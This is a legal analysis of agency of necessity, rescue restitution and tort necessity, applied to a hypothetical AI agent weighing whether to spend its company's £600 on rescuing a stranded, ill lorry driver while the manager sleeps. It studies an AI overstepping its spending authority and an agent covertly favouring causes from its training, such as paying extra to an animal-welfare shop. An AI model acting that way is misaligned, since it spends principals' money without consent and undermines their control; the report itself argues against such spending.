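The New Hampshire Supreme Court surveyed the American decisions in *Sheehan v. Elliott Manufacturing Co* (1929) and thought that Indiana's courts had gone furthest. Employees were the most common beneficiaries. Arkansas adopted the rule for them in *Arkansas Southern Railroad Company v. Loughridge* (1898). A brakeman had fallen from a train, and a doctor among the passengers stopped the bleeding and later amputated his leg. Chief Justice Bunn still called the rule "extraordinary" and wanted courts to construe it "most strictly". He thought the result was fair because the employer had a greater obligation to act than anyone else.

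The case law gives only weak support for extending this authority to passengers. The New Hampshire judges cited an Arkansas case, *St. Louis, Arkansas & Texas Railway Company v. Hoover* (1890), as doing so, but the doctor in that case lost, and the court only assumed that *McMurray* was right. The conductor had told Dr Hoover that he could not bind the company without instructions, and then received a telegram from the railway's manager. The court held that any emergency authority ended once the company's general agent knew of the injury and was in touch with the conductor. Nobody proved the telegram's contents, so the doctor could not show express authority either. In *Scullin et al., Receivers, v. Routh* (1917), the same court stated that the rule covered both employees and passengers, but it decided that case on another ground.

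The Supreme Court of Arkansas went further in *Bonnette v. St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company* (1908). According to the complaint, a train at Montrose ran over Fred Ross one night in January 1907 and crushed both his thighs. Ross was neither an employee nor a passenger. The conductor engaged Dr Bonnette, who amputated both legs with another doctor's help and asked the railway for $124.50. The railway argued that it owed Ross nothing, so its conductor could not spend its money on him. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but the Supreme Court allowed it to proceed.

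Judge Wood collected cases that based the duty to help on common humanity. In one, from Maryland, railway staff had found a man unconscious on the front of their engine after a collision, taken him for dead and locked him up. The court held the company responsible for how its staff had treated him. Wood recognized that if humanity creates the duty, it cannot matter whether the victim is an employee, a passenger or a trespasser. He neither approved nor rejected that view, and based his decision on the interest of the railway in the case before him. He reasoned that nobody could yet know whether the railway had been at fault, so the conductor had implied authority to reduce the damages it might later have to pay.

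Under the *Bonnette* reasoning, the railway that pays for the surgery also benefits from it. Suppose the railway had a one-in-ten chance of being liable to Ross, and prompt surgery would cut the damages by $2,000. The surgery would save the railway $200 on average, which is more than the $124.50 bill. Ross benefited far more than the railway did, but the conductor could still say that he was protecting his principal.

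Courts disagreed about trespassers. In Indiana, Chief Judge Ibach held in *Vandalia Railroad v. Bryan* (1915) that a station master could engage a doctor for Carl Holsappel after one of the railway's trains nearly severed one of his legs and crushed his other foot. That evening the station master telephoned Dr Bryan to say that Holsappel had been trespassing and the railway would pay for nothing more. Bryan answered that the man would die without care. The railway still refused to pay, and so did the local official responsible for poor relief. The doctors amputated anyway the next morning and treated Holsappel for about six weeks.

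A jury awarded Bryan $350, but the appeal court set the award aside. Ibach held that Holsappel's trespassing did not affect the station master's authority to hire a doctor, because the emergency left no time to investigate. But that authority covered only first aid and ended when the station master reached his superiors. Bryan had given no separate evidence of what the first aid was worth, so the court could not calculate what the railway owed him.

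The Supreme Court of North Carolina had reached the opposite conclusion in *Adams & Reid v. Southern Railway Co* (1899). A freight train ran into a washout near Gastonia at about 2.30 a.m., and seven cars went down, carrying men who were stealing a ride. The conductor and engineer called in a medical firm. At nine o'clock, after the doctors had treated the men, the superintendent telegraphed from Charlotte that "we will not bear any expense in connection with injured tramps". The court said that a conductor may sometimes engage a physician for employees or passengers in an emergency, but has no authority to do so for trespassers.

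The difference may be partly due to what the railway staff knew. The station master in Indiana hired Bryan before learning that Holsappel was a trespasser, and Ibach judged his authority on the facts known at the time. The conductor in North Carolina was running a freight train, so he could hardly have taken the men for passengers. The trading company's AI agent is in a worse position than either, because it is clear from the start that the driver works for somebody else and that the company did nothing to hurt him.

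That last point separates the driver from everyone in these cases. A railway's operations had injured Coon, Ross, Holsappel and the men at Gastonia, and the Louisiana truck driver in *Barnes* had run over the boy he took to hospital. None of the courts had to decide whether a conductor could hire a surgeon for a passer-by who fell ill beside the track.

### How much the conductor could spend

Courts that accepted the rule kept the spending small. In *Louisville, New Albany & Chicago Railway Co. v. Smith*, the Indiana Supreme Court held that a conductor's authority ended once he had hired one competent surgeon, because the company had then done everything it was morally or legally bound to do. The *Hoover* court would not let a surgeon recover what he had paid for his patient's board. Judges disagreed about paying for the surgeon's assistants. In *Bonnette*, the conductor's authority did not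 cover contracts the surgeon made with others, while Ibach would have let Dr Bryan charge for colleagues whose help the emergency made absolutely necessary.

These limits partly replace the cap that the value of the goods sets in a cargo case. A leg has no market price that a court could compare with the surgeon's bill, so the court asks what the patient needed before someone else could take over. The New Hampshire judges thought the emergency authority would ordinarily last long enough for the doctor to contact the employer and, if the employer refused to go on paying, to notify the authorities or anyone else responsible for the patient. Under the same approach, an agent could pay for the ill lorry driver's help only until the ambulance arrived.

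### Why the railway had to pay

The New Hampshire Supreme Court found no agreement about the basis of the rule. Some judges relied on humanity, and others on a benefit to the employer, such as getting skilled workers back sooner or reducing damages. A Nebraska court said that the emergency itself required the rule, an explanation that the treatise writer Floyd Mechem thought "not entirely easy to support".

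Mechem was right to be doubtful, because an emergency shows that somebody should act without showing who should pay. A benefit to the employer is a reason for the employer to pay, but it doesn't cover a stranger whose recovery is worth nothing to the employer. Of these reasons, only humanity is broad enough to cover the ill driver, and the Arkansas judges declined to endorse it when they saw how far it reached.

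The rule that the New Hampshire judges preferred depended on the relationship between employer and employee. The business had to be dangerous to its employees, and the injured worker had to have no one but the employer to turn to for immediate help. The judges also accepted that an agent facing an accident may take the steps that an ordinary person in his place would understand his employer to expect. They quoted the law professor Francis Bohlen, who thought that these steps could include acts the employer had no legal duty to perform. Even then, the agent's authority depends on the employer's expectations. The doctor in *Sheehan* lost because the record showed little more than the company's name, the superintendent's job title and an injury at work.

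The agent's rank also mattered to English courts. Elliott cited *Walker v Great Western Railway* (1867), which held that a railway's general manager could engage a surgeon for an injured employee. During the argument Kelly CB, who later decided the case of Swaffield's horse, asked whether a board had to meet before a man with two broken legs could see a doctor.

A junior employee had less freedom, even to help a colleague. In *Houghton v Pilkington* (1912), a worker in charge of his employer's cart asked a bystander to climb in and help an injured fellow worker. The bystander was hurt through the worker's carelessness and sued the employer. The court held that the employer was not liable, because the worker had no implied authority to invite the bystander onto the cart and the accident had not given him any.

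*Houghton* was about negligence, not a fee, but it matters here because the worker's request exposed his employer to a new liability. American law may be a little more flexible. In *Russell v. Cutshall* (1943), a North Carolina case about a soft-drinks company's driver, the court started from the same rule that a driver ordinarily cannot invite outsiders to ride, but accepted that the circumstances at the time may create an exception.

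### The rule against gifts

An agent may not give away the principal's property without clear authority, as Russell J said of attorneys in Terrington's case. The American rule in § 8.05 and the Swiss requirement of special authority for gifts have much the same effect.

The recovery firm earns its £600, but the payment is still a gift to the driver, who receives a service worth £600 and gives the company nothing for it. In *Loughridge*, Chief Justice Bunn said that even an agent with general power to make contracts is not ordinarily authorised to take on liabilities for the company "properly resting upon another". The AI agent would be taking on such a liability if the driver or his employer ought to pay for the rescue.

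The surgeon cases are compatible with this rule because the courts found a reason for the payment other than generosity. In *McMurray* the railway had a duty to its brakeman, and in *Bonnette* paying could reduce the damages the railway might owe. Neither reason applies when the AI agent helps the ill driver.

A principal can avoid the problem by giving authority in advance. The railway in *Scullin* had a written rule for accidents in which "persons or employees" were injured. If no company surgeon was available and the officer in charge could not get instructions, he could call the nearest surgeon to give first aid until a company surgeon took over. The company's claim agent used that rule to engage Dr Routh for Ernest Cook, who had broken his leg in a collision. The court upheld a verdict of $210 for Routh's 28 further visits, at $7.50 each. It said that implied emergency authority did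 not apply because the rule had given the claim agent express authority.

### The argument for extending the doctrine

The main argument for letting an agent help strangers does not establish that the agent has authority to spend its principal's money, though each of its premises has some truth in it. The premises are that a decent principal would consent to a modest payment that might save a life, that a life is worth more than money, that the cost is small, and that the person rescued can repay it. The argument concludes that an agent that cannot reach its principal should have authority to pay.

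The railways show how much principals differ in their willingness to pay for a stranger's care. This weakens the premise about consent, though the premise is attractive because many managers would be horrified to learn that their software had left a man in the snow to save £600. The railway in *Chicago, Rock Island & Pac. Rd. Co. v. Britt* had a contract with a surgeon for emergency care of injured trespassers until friends or public authorities could take them. The railway in *Vandalia* refused to pay for further care even when a doctor said that the patient would die without it, and the superintendent in Charlotte refused any expense for tramps. An agent who presumed consent would have been right about the first company and wrong about the other two.

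One could reply that those two companies were not decent and that the law should ask what a decent principal would want, but that question is no longer about the actual owner of the money. Courts sometimes ask what a person who has lost mental capacity would have wanted done with his property, but a sleeping manager can answer for herself in a few hours. If the agent has good evidence that she would agree, such as a company policy or her decision in a similar case, it may already have implied authority under a rule like § 2.02, in which case it does not need agency of necessity. The premise about consent therefore matters most when the agent has no such evidence, and that is when its guess about her wishes is least reliable.

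Elliott's comparison between a death and a "pecuniary loss" is the strongest support for the premise that life outweighs money, which nobody in these cases denied. But the comparison doesn't show who should pay. It is an equally good reason for the recovery firm to work without payment, for the driver's employer to pay, or for a neighbour with a tractor to set out at once. Elliott did not rely on the comparison alone, since he had already argued that the employer had a duty to help an injured worker. Legislatures can create a duty to strangers, as they have for ships' masters who find people in danger at sea, but the trading company has no comparable duty to the driver.

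The premise also has no natural limit. An AI agent that reads messages all night may hear from many people in serious need, and charities could tell it about others whose lives £600 might save. The cargo doctrine avoids this problem because an agent is responsible only for the goods in its charge, and the surgeon cases avoid it because a railway injures a limited number of people.

Even if £600 is small beside the company's turnover, courts look at the kind of act as well as the amount when deciding whether an agent had authority. The bill in *Bonnette* was only slightly larger than the one in *McMurray*, and neither court treated the low price as a reason for authority. Small payments also add up. Eight £600 rescues, each of which would look reasonable by itself, would use £4,800 of the AI agent's £5,000 daily budget and leave £200 for deliveries.

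Repayment is uncertain too. The law does not always let a rescuer recover from the person rescued, and a claim is worth little against someone who has no money. The railway in *Vandalia* tried to get Dr Bryan's fees from the poor-relief officials of two townships, but nobody paid. Even if the driver repays the £600, the company will have made him an unsecured loan without the consent of anyone authorised to lend its money.

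The surgeon cases support a smaller extension. If the principal's activities have injured someone, or the person in danger is its employee, an agent that cannot get instructions should have authority to buy immediate help. The principal then has a duty to the person or a liability to limit, so it makes sense to treat the expense as the principal's own. If the trading company's lorry had hit the driver, the AI agent could rely on *Bonnette* in Arkansas, though an English court would not be bound to follow it.

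### Helping at one's own cost

People usually admire a rescuer for giving something up. Suppose a transport clerk at the trading company receives the 3 a.m. message and pays the £600 with her own card. She risks not being reimbursed, but the manager can hear the whole story in the morning and decide whether the company should be generous. If she uses the company's card instead, she makes that decision for the company and spends its money before the manager wakes up.

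An AI agent has no card of its own, so it can buy help only at somebody else's expense. But as Ibach noted, a person who summons medical aid for someone else does not ordinarily have to pay for it unless their relationship creates a duty to provide it. The agent can therefore call the emergency services, give them the driver's exact position and keep trying the manager, as long as it does not promise that the company will pay. It can also ask the driver's own employer to authorise the £600.

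## Other legal grounds for helping one person at another's expense

Agency of necessity gives the AI agent no clear authority to spend the trading company's £600 on the ill lorry driver. Other areas of law also deal with people who help without permission, and several of them require the person helped to pay. If the driver owed the company the £600, the company's loss would be smaller and perhaps temporary, but the AI agent would still need a reason for spending the company's money.

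### Managing a stranger's affairs

Suppose a storm tears a hole in a roof while the owner is abroad, and a neighbour pays a builder to cover it. An English court would start from the rule in *Falcke* that volunteers get nothing. In civil-law systems, which developed from Roman law, the neighbour can usually claim the cost from the owner under *negotiorum gestio*, which means managing another person's affairs without being asked.

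Negotiorum gestio seems to have begun with a Roman magistrate's edict about people who had conducted lawsuits for absent friends (Lorenzen, 1928, *Negotiorum Gestio in Roman and Modern Civil Law*). Jurists extended the rule to repairing houses, supplying medicine and paying debts. The emperor Justinian's *Institutes* justified it by general convenience, since people might have to leave suddenly on urgent business, and nobody would look after their affairs without a way to recover the expense.

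Roman law reimbursed a helper who had no duty to act, acted in the other person's interest, expected repayment and did not go against that person's express wishes. The owner usually had to be unable to deal with the matter, and the help had to be useful when it was given, even if it ultimately failed. For example, a neighbour who hired a builder to repair a storm-damaged roof could recover the cost even if the work was done properly and a second storm then destroyed the roof. But a helper got nothing for repairing a house that its owner had abandoned because repairs were too expensive.

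Jansen (2012) explains in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* that the Romans mostly applied negotiorum gestio to financial interests, and that it grew out of social duties between friends and between masters and their clients. Help in emergencies became the standard example only in the nineteenth century, after natural-law writers had begun to explain the claim by the owner's presumed consent.

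The modern codes differ in how much they require of each side. Article 1301 of the French Civil Code, in the French Ministry of Justice's translation, applies to someone who "knowingly and usefully" manages another's affairs without being bound to do so, if the other person does not know or does not object. The helper must take reasonable care and carry on until that person can take over. The person helped must honour commitments the helper made for his benefit, repay expenses with interest and compensate the helper for any harm suffered. The duty to carry on could be expensive for whoever rescued the driver, because more bills might follow the £600.

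Under section 683 of the German Civil Code, the helper can claim expenses if stepping in matched both the interest and the real or presumed will of the person helped. Otherwise section 684 generally limits the claim to what that person gained. A helper who should have realised that the help was unwanted must pay for any damage it causes, even if the helper acted carefully. Section 680 makes a helper who tries to avert imminent danger liable only for intentional wrongdoing and gross negligence. The German Federal Ministry of Justice's translation titles this section "Agency of necessity", but it has little to do with the English doctrine and gives nobody power to sign a contract for somebody else.

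Some legal systems in the French tradition let the helper make contracts that bind the person helped. Jansen notes that this power is fairly recent in civil law, whereas the common law has long given ships' captains a comparable one.

### What the person helped would want

The codes call the helper an "agent" and the person helped the "principal", although no one has appointed the helper. In the driver's case, the driver is the "principal", not the trading company. His wishes are therefore the ones that matter under *negotiorum gestio*, and a man stranded in the snow presumably wants to be rescued. The manager's wishes, which caused so much difficulty under agency of necessity, do not affect whether the driver owes anything for the help.

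Lorenzen explains that under German law, if the person knew the facts and had a view, that view counts as his wishes, and help that conforms to it is conclusively in his interest. If he did not know the facts, the court considers all the circumstances, including any the helper knew nothing about, to work out what he would have wanted. A careful helper can therefore guess wrongly and not be reimbursed. Jansen reports that some writers wanted to reimburse helpers who made mistakes without negligence, but that this has never been part of the law of *negotiorum gestio*. Austrian law, as Lorenzen describes it, likewise requires the danger to have been real. If a fraudster invented a stranded driver, a helper who sent a recovery truck would have nobody in danger to claim from.

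Giovannini (2024) observes in *D. 3,5,45 pr.-1* that a helper usually has no reliable information about what the other person wants. The AI agent does, because the driver has just sent it a message. Under section 681, a helper must notify the person and, unless delay is dangerous, wait for a decision, which here would take a minute. The AI agent could ask the driver whether he wants the recovery firm at £600 and whether he will pay. If he agrees, his promise is a better basis for a claim than anything a court could presume about him, and he may be able to give the firm his card number himself.

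German law disregards the wishes of the person helped in a few cases. Under section 679, a helper can claim even if that person objected, as long as the person would otherwise have failed to perform a duty in time and the duty was either one of statutory maintenance or one whose performance was in the public interest. Lorenzen gives burial of the dead as an example of a public-interest duty, and Roman law had already made an exception for funeral expenses. If the driver's employer had a duty of this kind to get him out of the snow, someone who performed it might be able to claim from the employer. Judge Elliott thought the employer should pay in the surgeon cases too, but to reach that result he had to find that the conductor had authority.

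A helper who did not intend to ask for repayment has no claim under section 685. Roman jurists likewise refused to reimburse a man who had supported his sister's daughter out of affection. If an AI agent sends £600 as an act of kindness, the company could therefore lose its best chance of getting the money back.

None of these rules allows a helper to take the money from someone else. Lorenzen discusses a person who carries out one client's instructions while also intending to act for an outsider. That person may have a legal relationship with the client under their agreement and another with the outsider under *negotiorum gestio*. Under German law, usually only the relationship with the client exists, because someone following instructions normally intends to act for the person who gave them. Even where both exist, helping the outsider does not excuse a breach of the client's instructions.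 Section 665 and similar rules for appointed agents still govern what the AI agent may do with the company's money.

### Whether the common law has an equivalent

Writers disagree about how different the common law is. In 1928, Lorenzen stated the traditional view that in Anglo-American law, someone who meddles in another's affairs must pay for any damage and acquires no rights, except where a sense of duty required the help and the recipient ought to pay for the benefit. Jansen also finds no general institution in the modern common law, only similar remedies in very specific circumstances.

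Sheehan (2008), in *Negotiorum Gestio*, argues that English law does recognise a form of negotiorum gestio, though one very different from Germany's. On his account, it lets helpers recover their expenses and losses, and gives them a defence if they are sued for an intentional wrong such as trespass, but careless helpers remain liable for negligence.

The dispute is partly about how many separate remedies amount to an institution. English law reimburses some helpers, including salvors and the bailees in *The Winson*, but those bailees already had the wheat in their charge. The neighbour who pays for the roof is a volunteer, so Jansen's description fits the English cases better on whether there is a general right to reimbursement.

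There are arguments for and against adopting such a right in the common law. Justinian's argument that people will help less often if they must bear the cost still has force. Jansen reports a related argument from economists: when two people would both gain from an agreement but cannot make one in time, the law can supply the terms they would probably have chosen. Bowen LJ's objection to liabilities imposed behind people's backs weighs against the right. Civil-law courts have had trouble with it too. French and German judges began awarding professional helpers a fee as well as expenses, then became stricter after people claimed payment for unwanted medical treatment and for tracing heirs without being asked.

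Jansen calls *negotiorum gestio* a "legal chameleon" and doubts that one set of conditions can sensibly govern repayment, fees, compensation for injuries and the power to make contracts. That is a good reason for common-law courts to develop particular claims rather than adopt the whole institution. Almost everyone would agree to be saved, so the best candidate is a claim for saving life, which American law already recognizes.

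### Payment for emergency treatment

*Cotnam v. Wisdom*, decided by the Arkansas Supreme Court in 1907, concerned a man named Harrison who was thrown from a streetcar and knocked unconscious. A spectator called Dr Wisdom, who brought in an experienced surgeon, Dr Abel. They opened Harrison's skull to treat the fracture, but he died without waking up. The doctors claimed $2,000 from his estate, and a jury awarded them $650.

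The estate's lawyers argued that Harrison could not have agreed to anything. Chief Justice Hill accepted that there was no real agreement, but said the law creates a fictional contract to give the doctors a remedy. The operation had failed, but a surgeon who uses proper skill and care earns the reasonable price whatever the result. Arkansas thus let doctors recover payment without any benefit to the patient, at least for emergency surgery, before Lorenzen described recovery without benefit as the most distinctive feature of *negotiorum gestio* and a striking contrast with Anglo-American law.

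The court nevertheless reversed the award because the jury had heard that Harrison was a bachelor whose $18,500 estate would go to nieces and nephews. Hill thought that a patient's wealth might help to interpret a real contract if both sides had considered it, but Harrison was unconscious and could not have done so. The doctors' fee had to be the same for "prince or pauper". Two judges agreed that the doctors should be paid and that the evidence about the heirs was improper, but would have let the jury consider the size of the estate.

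The modern rule is in § 20 of the American Law Institute's third Restatement of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment (2011). It covers anyone who "performs, supplies, or obtains" professional services that another person needs to protect life or health, if the circumstances justify acting without a request. The person helped owes a reasonable charge. Because the section covers only professional services, a surgeon can claim a fee under it, but a passer-by who pulls a man from a burning car cannot. Casebriefs' *Nursing Care Services Inc v Dobos* summarises the American exception for emergencies as requiring that the provider had no reason to suspect the patient would refuse.

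The word "obtains" matters for the trading company because it covers someone who pays a professional to help. A company that paid £600 to have a sick man rescued might therefore recover a reasonable charge from him. The parties would argue about whether a recovery firm provides "professional services" and whether it was reasonable to go ahead without first settling who would pay. *Cotnam* also leaves a practical problem, because the doctors in that case worked first and billed later, whereas the recovery firm wants its money before it sets out.

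The spectator who called Dr Wisdom owed him nothing, and neither did the spectator's employer, if there was one. In the railway surgeon cases, a doctor claimed payment from the company whose employee had called him. Chest of Books' *Sundry Instances Of The Obligation*, from an old treatise on quasi-contracts, argues that conductors had no actual authority to hire doctors and that those cases involved no genuine contract. If so, they are weaker support for an agent's power to spend than the judges' language suggests.

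Courts have been less generous to others who rescue people on land. McInnes (1994) points out in *Restitution and the Rescue of Life* that the law has long treated rescuers at sea differently.

### Using someone else's property to prevent harm

Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as trespass, sometimes allows a person to use another's property without permission in an emergency. The best-known American case on who pays for the resulting damage is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (1910). The steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth on 27 November 1905 when a storm began. By the time the crew finished, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour, no tug could come, and leaving was too dangerous. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they frayed, while the waves repeatedly threw it against the dock.

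The jury put the damage at $500. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the shipowner had to pay, even though prudent seamanship had required the master to stay. Justice O'Brien, writing for the majority, distinguished the case from one in which the storm alone caused the damage, because the crew had deliberately held the ship in place, which saved her but damaged the dock. He compared the master to a starving man who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it once he can. The dissenting judges thought the dock owner had accepted the risk of storms by letting ships tie up there.

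O'Brien's rule also discourages careless sacrifices. A shipowner who must pay for damage to the dock has reason to risk it only when the ship is worth more than the likely repair bill. The AI agent has no such reason to be careful with the £600, because it would be spending the company's money for the driver's benefit.

In *Re F* (1990), the House of Lords held that doctors could lawfully sterilise a woman who lacked the capacity to consent. Lord Goff distinguished three kinds of necessity. Public necessity covers interference with property for the public good, such as pulling down a house to stop a great fire. Private necessity covers interference to protect oneself or one's own property, such as entering a neighbour's land to stop a fire spreading. The third is action to help another person without his consent, such as dragging him out of the path of a car.

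That last category justified the operation. It applies only if the helper cannot practicably communicate with the person being helped, and does what a reasonable person would do in that person's best interests. Lord Goff ruled out acting against the person's known wishes, or when someone more suitable is available and willing. These conditions closely resemble those for agency of necessity. Both sets assume that the person who has not consented is the person who benefits, but in the driver's case the company has not consented and the driver benefits. *Re F* was also about whether the treatment was lawful, and did not settle who pays for help.

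Necessity can justify using someone else's property to save a life, but English judges apply this defence narrowly. In *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971), the Court of Appeal rejected it for homeless families who had moved into empty council houses. Lord Denning accepted that great and imminent danger to life could justify encroaching on property, but feared that allowing homelessness as a defence would open "a door which no man could shut".

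If the driver broke a window to shelter in the company's empty depot, he would have a good argument from necessity, though under *Vincent* he would have to pay for the window. Using £600 of the company's money to pay the recovery firm is different, because anyone's money would do, whereas the depot is the one building he can reach.

Under § 263 of the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts, a helper may use one person's goods to save somebody else where this is reasonable and necessary to prevent serious harm, but is liable for the harm done to the goods. A clerk who used a stranger's blanket to put out a fire on a colleague's coat would owe the stranger for the blanket.

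### Giving what an incapacitated person would have given

English courts have sometimes let one person receive another's money without having to repay it. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), relatives of a mentally incapacitated man wanted support from his estate. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, said that the court had to consider the man's own situation, including his chance of recovery, and ignore his relatives' hopes of inheriting. But if his estate was large and close relatives had too little to live on, the court could provide for them, because he would probably have done so himself.

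This approach became known as substituted judgment. The court tries to decide as the particular person would have, although Lord Eldon also relied on what most wealthy men of the time would have wanted. He thought such a man would not want his brothers and sisters "sent into the world to disgrace him as beggars". The payment was therefore partly for the man's own benefit, because it protected his family's standing. Later courts also allowed payments to people who were not relatives. In *Re Earl of Carysfort* (1840), for example, the court allowed a pension for the earl's retired servant because it was satisfied that the earl would have approved.

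*Whitbread* is closer to the company's position than the other cases in one respect, because the owner of the money bears the cost permanently and somebody else benefits. But a judge decided, without urgency, before any money left the estate, and could ask how much the man had, what he needed and how he had treated the people who wanted help. The man could not decide for himself and might never have been able to, so waiting for him might have left his relatives without support for years.

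The manager, by contrast, can say what she wants in the morning. Evidence of her wishes might still support implied authority under ordinary agency law, but *Whitbread* does not give an agent a court's power to make gifts.

### Who pays

| Ground | Who may be helped | Whose property may be used | Who finally pays | The stranded driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Negotiorum gestio* | Someone whose affairs need attention and who would want the help | The helper's own money or work | The person helped, if the legal conditions hold | He might owe £600 to a helper who paid it, but that would not authorise the AI agent to use the company's money. |
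| Restitution for emergency help (*Cotnam*, § 20) | Someone who needs professional services to protect life or health | The professional's work, or the money of whoever obtains it | The patient or the patient's estate, even if treatment fails | He might owe a reasonable charge for the rescue, but he is awake and the AI agent can ask him to agree to pay. |
| Private necessity in tort (*Vincent*) | Someone in serious and immediate danger | Another person's property, if using it is necessary to avert the danger | The person who uses it, under the American rule | He could shelter in the company's depot and pay for the broken window, but his danger does not single out the company's bank account. |
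| Substituted judgment (*Whitbread*) | Mainly relatives and dependants | Money the incapacitated owner can spare, with a court's approval | The owner's estate | The manager is only asleep, and no court has approved a gift to him. |

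## Whether the law can treat an AI system as an agent, and who pays for its excess

So far, this report has put the trading company's AI agent in the position of ships' masters, train conductors and a helpful neighbour. Unlike those people, the AI agent is not a person in law, so it cannot be a legal agent, and a court cannot order it to pay for a mistake.

### Why software is not a legal agent

A legal agent consents to act for the principal, owes the principal duties and can be sued for breaching them. Under comment e to § 1.04 of the third Restatement of Agency, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent as the common law defines those roles. The comment describes programs as "at present" only "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

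Some scholars have argued that software could be an agent. Samir Chopra and Laurence White pointed out that an agent needs little legal capacity of its own, since a child who cannot make a binding contract for herself can make one for her parent. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, reply that even a child must understand enough to consent to being an agent. They also cite the Restatement's example of a child who buys things online with a parent's permission, in which the child can bind the parent but the computer is not the parent's agent "because it is not a person". Seng and Tan would treat software as an instrument, so its actions would count as its user's own.

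They also relied on the limited abilities of software in 2021, and that part of their argument is now dated. Kolt notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology advances. But greater ability would not by itself give a program money to pay damages or let anyone sue it. That would require a change in the law, and Blycha, Myint and colleagues report in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that no AI system yet has legal personhood.

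Agency of necessity does not avoid the problem, because it removes only the need for the principal's consent. Blycha and colleagues mention the doctrine for that feature, citing *The Winson*, in their summary of how authority arises. The ship's master in *The Gratitudine* was a person with duties, even though the cargo owners had not appointed him. In the trading company's case, the principal is an ordinary company, but the law does not recognise the agent.

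Strictly, then, agency of necessity cannot give the AI agent any authority. If the software is the company's tool, the £600 payment is the company's own act, and there is no agent whose authority a court could assess. This could leave the company with less protection than it would have had with a human agent, because a company can sometimes disown an order placed by a warehouse hand but will find it harder to disown one placed by its own software.

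The few decisions on the subject favour holding the business responsible. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on an airline chatbot that offered a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this "remarkable" and held the airline responsible. Blycha and colleagues read *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about automated trading, as holding that a program's trades bound the business that deployed it even if no human had authorised or foreseen them. The dissenting judge objected that attributing a programmer's intention to an algorithm at the moment it acts is a fiction.

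Neither case involved software that knowingly spent its user's money on somebody else, so the point is unsettled. In a November 2026 filing that Blycha and colleagues quote, Anthropic told investors that it is "unclear whether, and under what circumstances" an AI agent's actions bind the user or the business that deployed it.

### Using agency law without a legal agent

Agency law may still be a useful guide to how AI agents should behave. Kolt uses it to analyse their problems and does not ask whether it applies to them directly. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not say which website to use, what to sell or how to find customers, so the agent must exercise discretion, as human agents have always had to.

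Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use implied authority to develop this comparison. In their example, a manager tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when others charge $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority, because the manager stressed the urgency and set no price limit. Developers face a similar problem when they train a model to act sensibly on incomplete instructions, a practice known as value alignment.

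An agent that fills gaps in its instructions might fill them with its own values, or its developer's. Desai and Riedl imagine an AI agent with a budget of $450 for a record player. It pays $350 for one when another shop sells the identical model for $300, because the first shop has promised to help end cruelty to animals and the agent's training favours that cause. The purchase is within budget, but the user has unknowingly given $50 to a cause that somebody else chose. Desai and Riedl consider this disloyal, and want developers to add loyalty to the usual aims of making models helpful, honest and harmless.

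The £600 for the ill lorry driver is a larger payment of the same kind. His need is far more pressing than a shop's policy on animals, but in both cases the agent spends the principal's money on a purpose the principal has not adopted.

Kolt puts less weight on single-minded loyalty and argues that AI agents should serve a wider range of interests than their users', because millions of agents that each pursue one user's goals could do a lot of harm to everyone else. This gives the driver less support than it may seem to. Kolt's examples are an online business that discriminates unfairly on price and one that buys products with an egregious environmental impact. They support a duty not to harm outsiders for the user's benefit, which is much narrower than a power to make gifts to them. Desai and Riedl also object that an agent meant to serve many people's values needs some ranking of them,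 or it cannot choose when they conflict.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, warns against relying at all on the comparison between AI agents and legal agents. Its main objection is that an AI agent follows rules from several sources, so no user can expect its undivided loyalty. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third builds a service on it, and the user gives instructions last. Complete obedience to the user would be dangerous too, since the agent would then carry out illegal or harmful orders. The paper also warns that people who hear the word "agent" may assume the software owes them a lawyer's or broker's duties, when the company behind it may have excluded most of those duties in its terms of service.

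This is a good reason not to infer legal duties from the name, but the comparison can still be useful. For example, the developer's rules might forbid fraud but leave the AI agent free to follow the trading company's wishes about how to spend the company's money. Desai and Riedl can still be right that the agent should give those wishes priority.

Emergencies get little attention in this debate. *Agents Aren't Agents* does not discuss them, and Desai and Riedl mainly consider ordinary purchases. Kolt describes one relevant rule, from § 3.15 of the third Restatement. An agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, but may do so in an emergency if it cannot communicate with the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. Kolt thinks the rule could perhaps be adapted for AI agents that delegate work to other AI agents. The adapted rule could let the company's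 agent hand the stranded fruit to another system with better access to recovery firms. It would not help the driver, because it too requires a threat to the principal's interests.

### The missing sanction

Agency of necessity leaves a lot to the judgment of the person on the spot. The law can allow this partly because a person who judges badly may have to pay. Miklos was liable for selling Sachs's furniture, and the railway in *Springer* was liable for selling the tomatoes without asking the owner. Desai and Riedl note that an agent who exceeds authority can also lose pay already earned, and that disloyalty can lead to punitive damages.

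These threats restrain generous agents as well as selfish ones. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an agent who has a limit of $100 for sending a document, spends $150, and must pay the extra $50 personally. A transport clerk who considers using the company's £600 to help the driver likewise knows that she may have to repay it. She has to consider whether she would still help at her own expense, whereas an AI agent can make the same choice without risking anything.

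One solution would be to give AI agents money of their own and train them to avoid losing it. Kolt reports the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that such an agent would have conflicts of interest whenever it worked for somebody else, and agency law exists largely to control those conflicts. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than bad motives. If the company's agent accepts a fraudster's story about stranded fruit, a fine would not teach it to look up the lorry's position.

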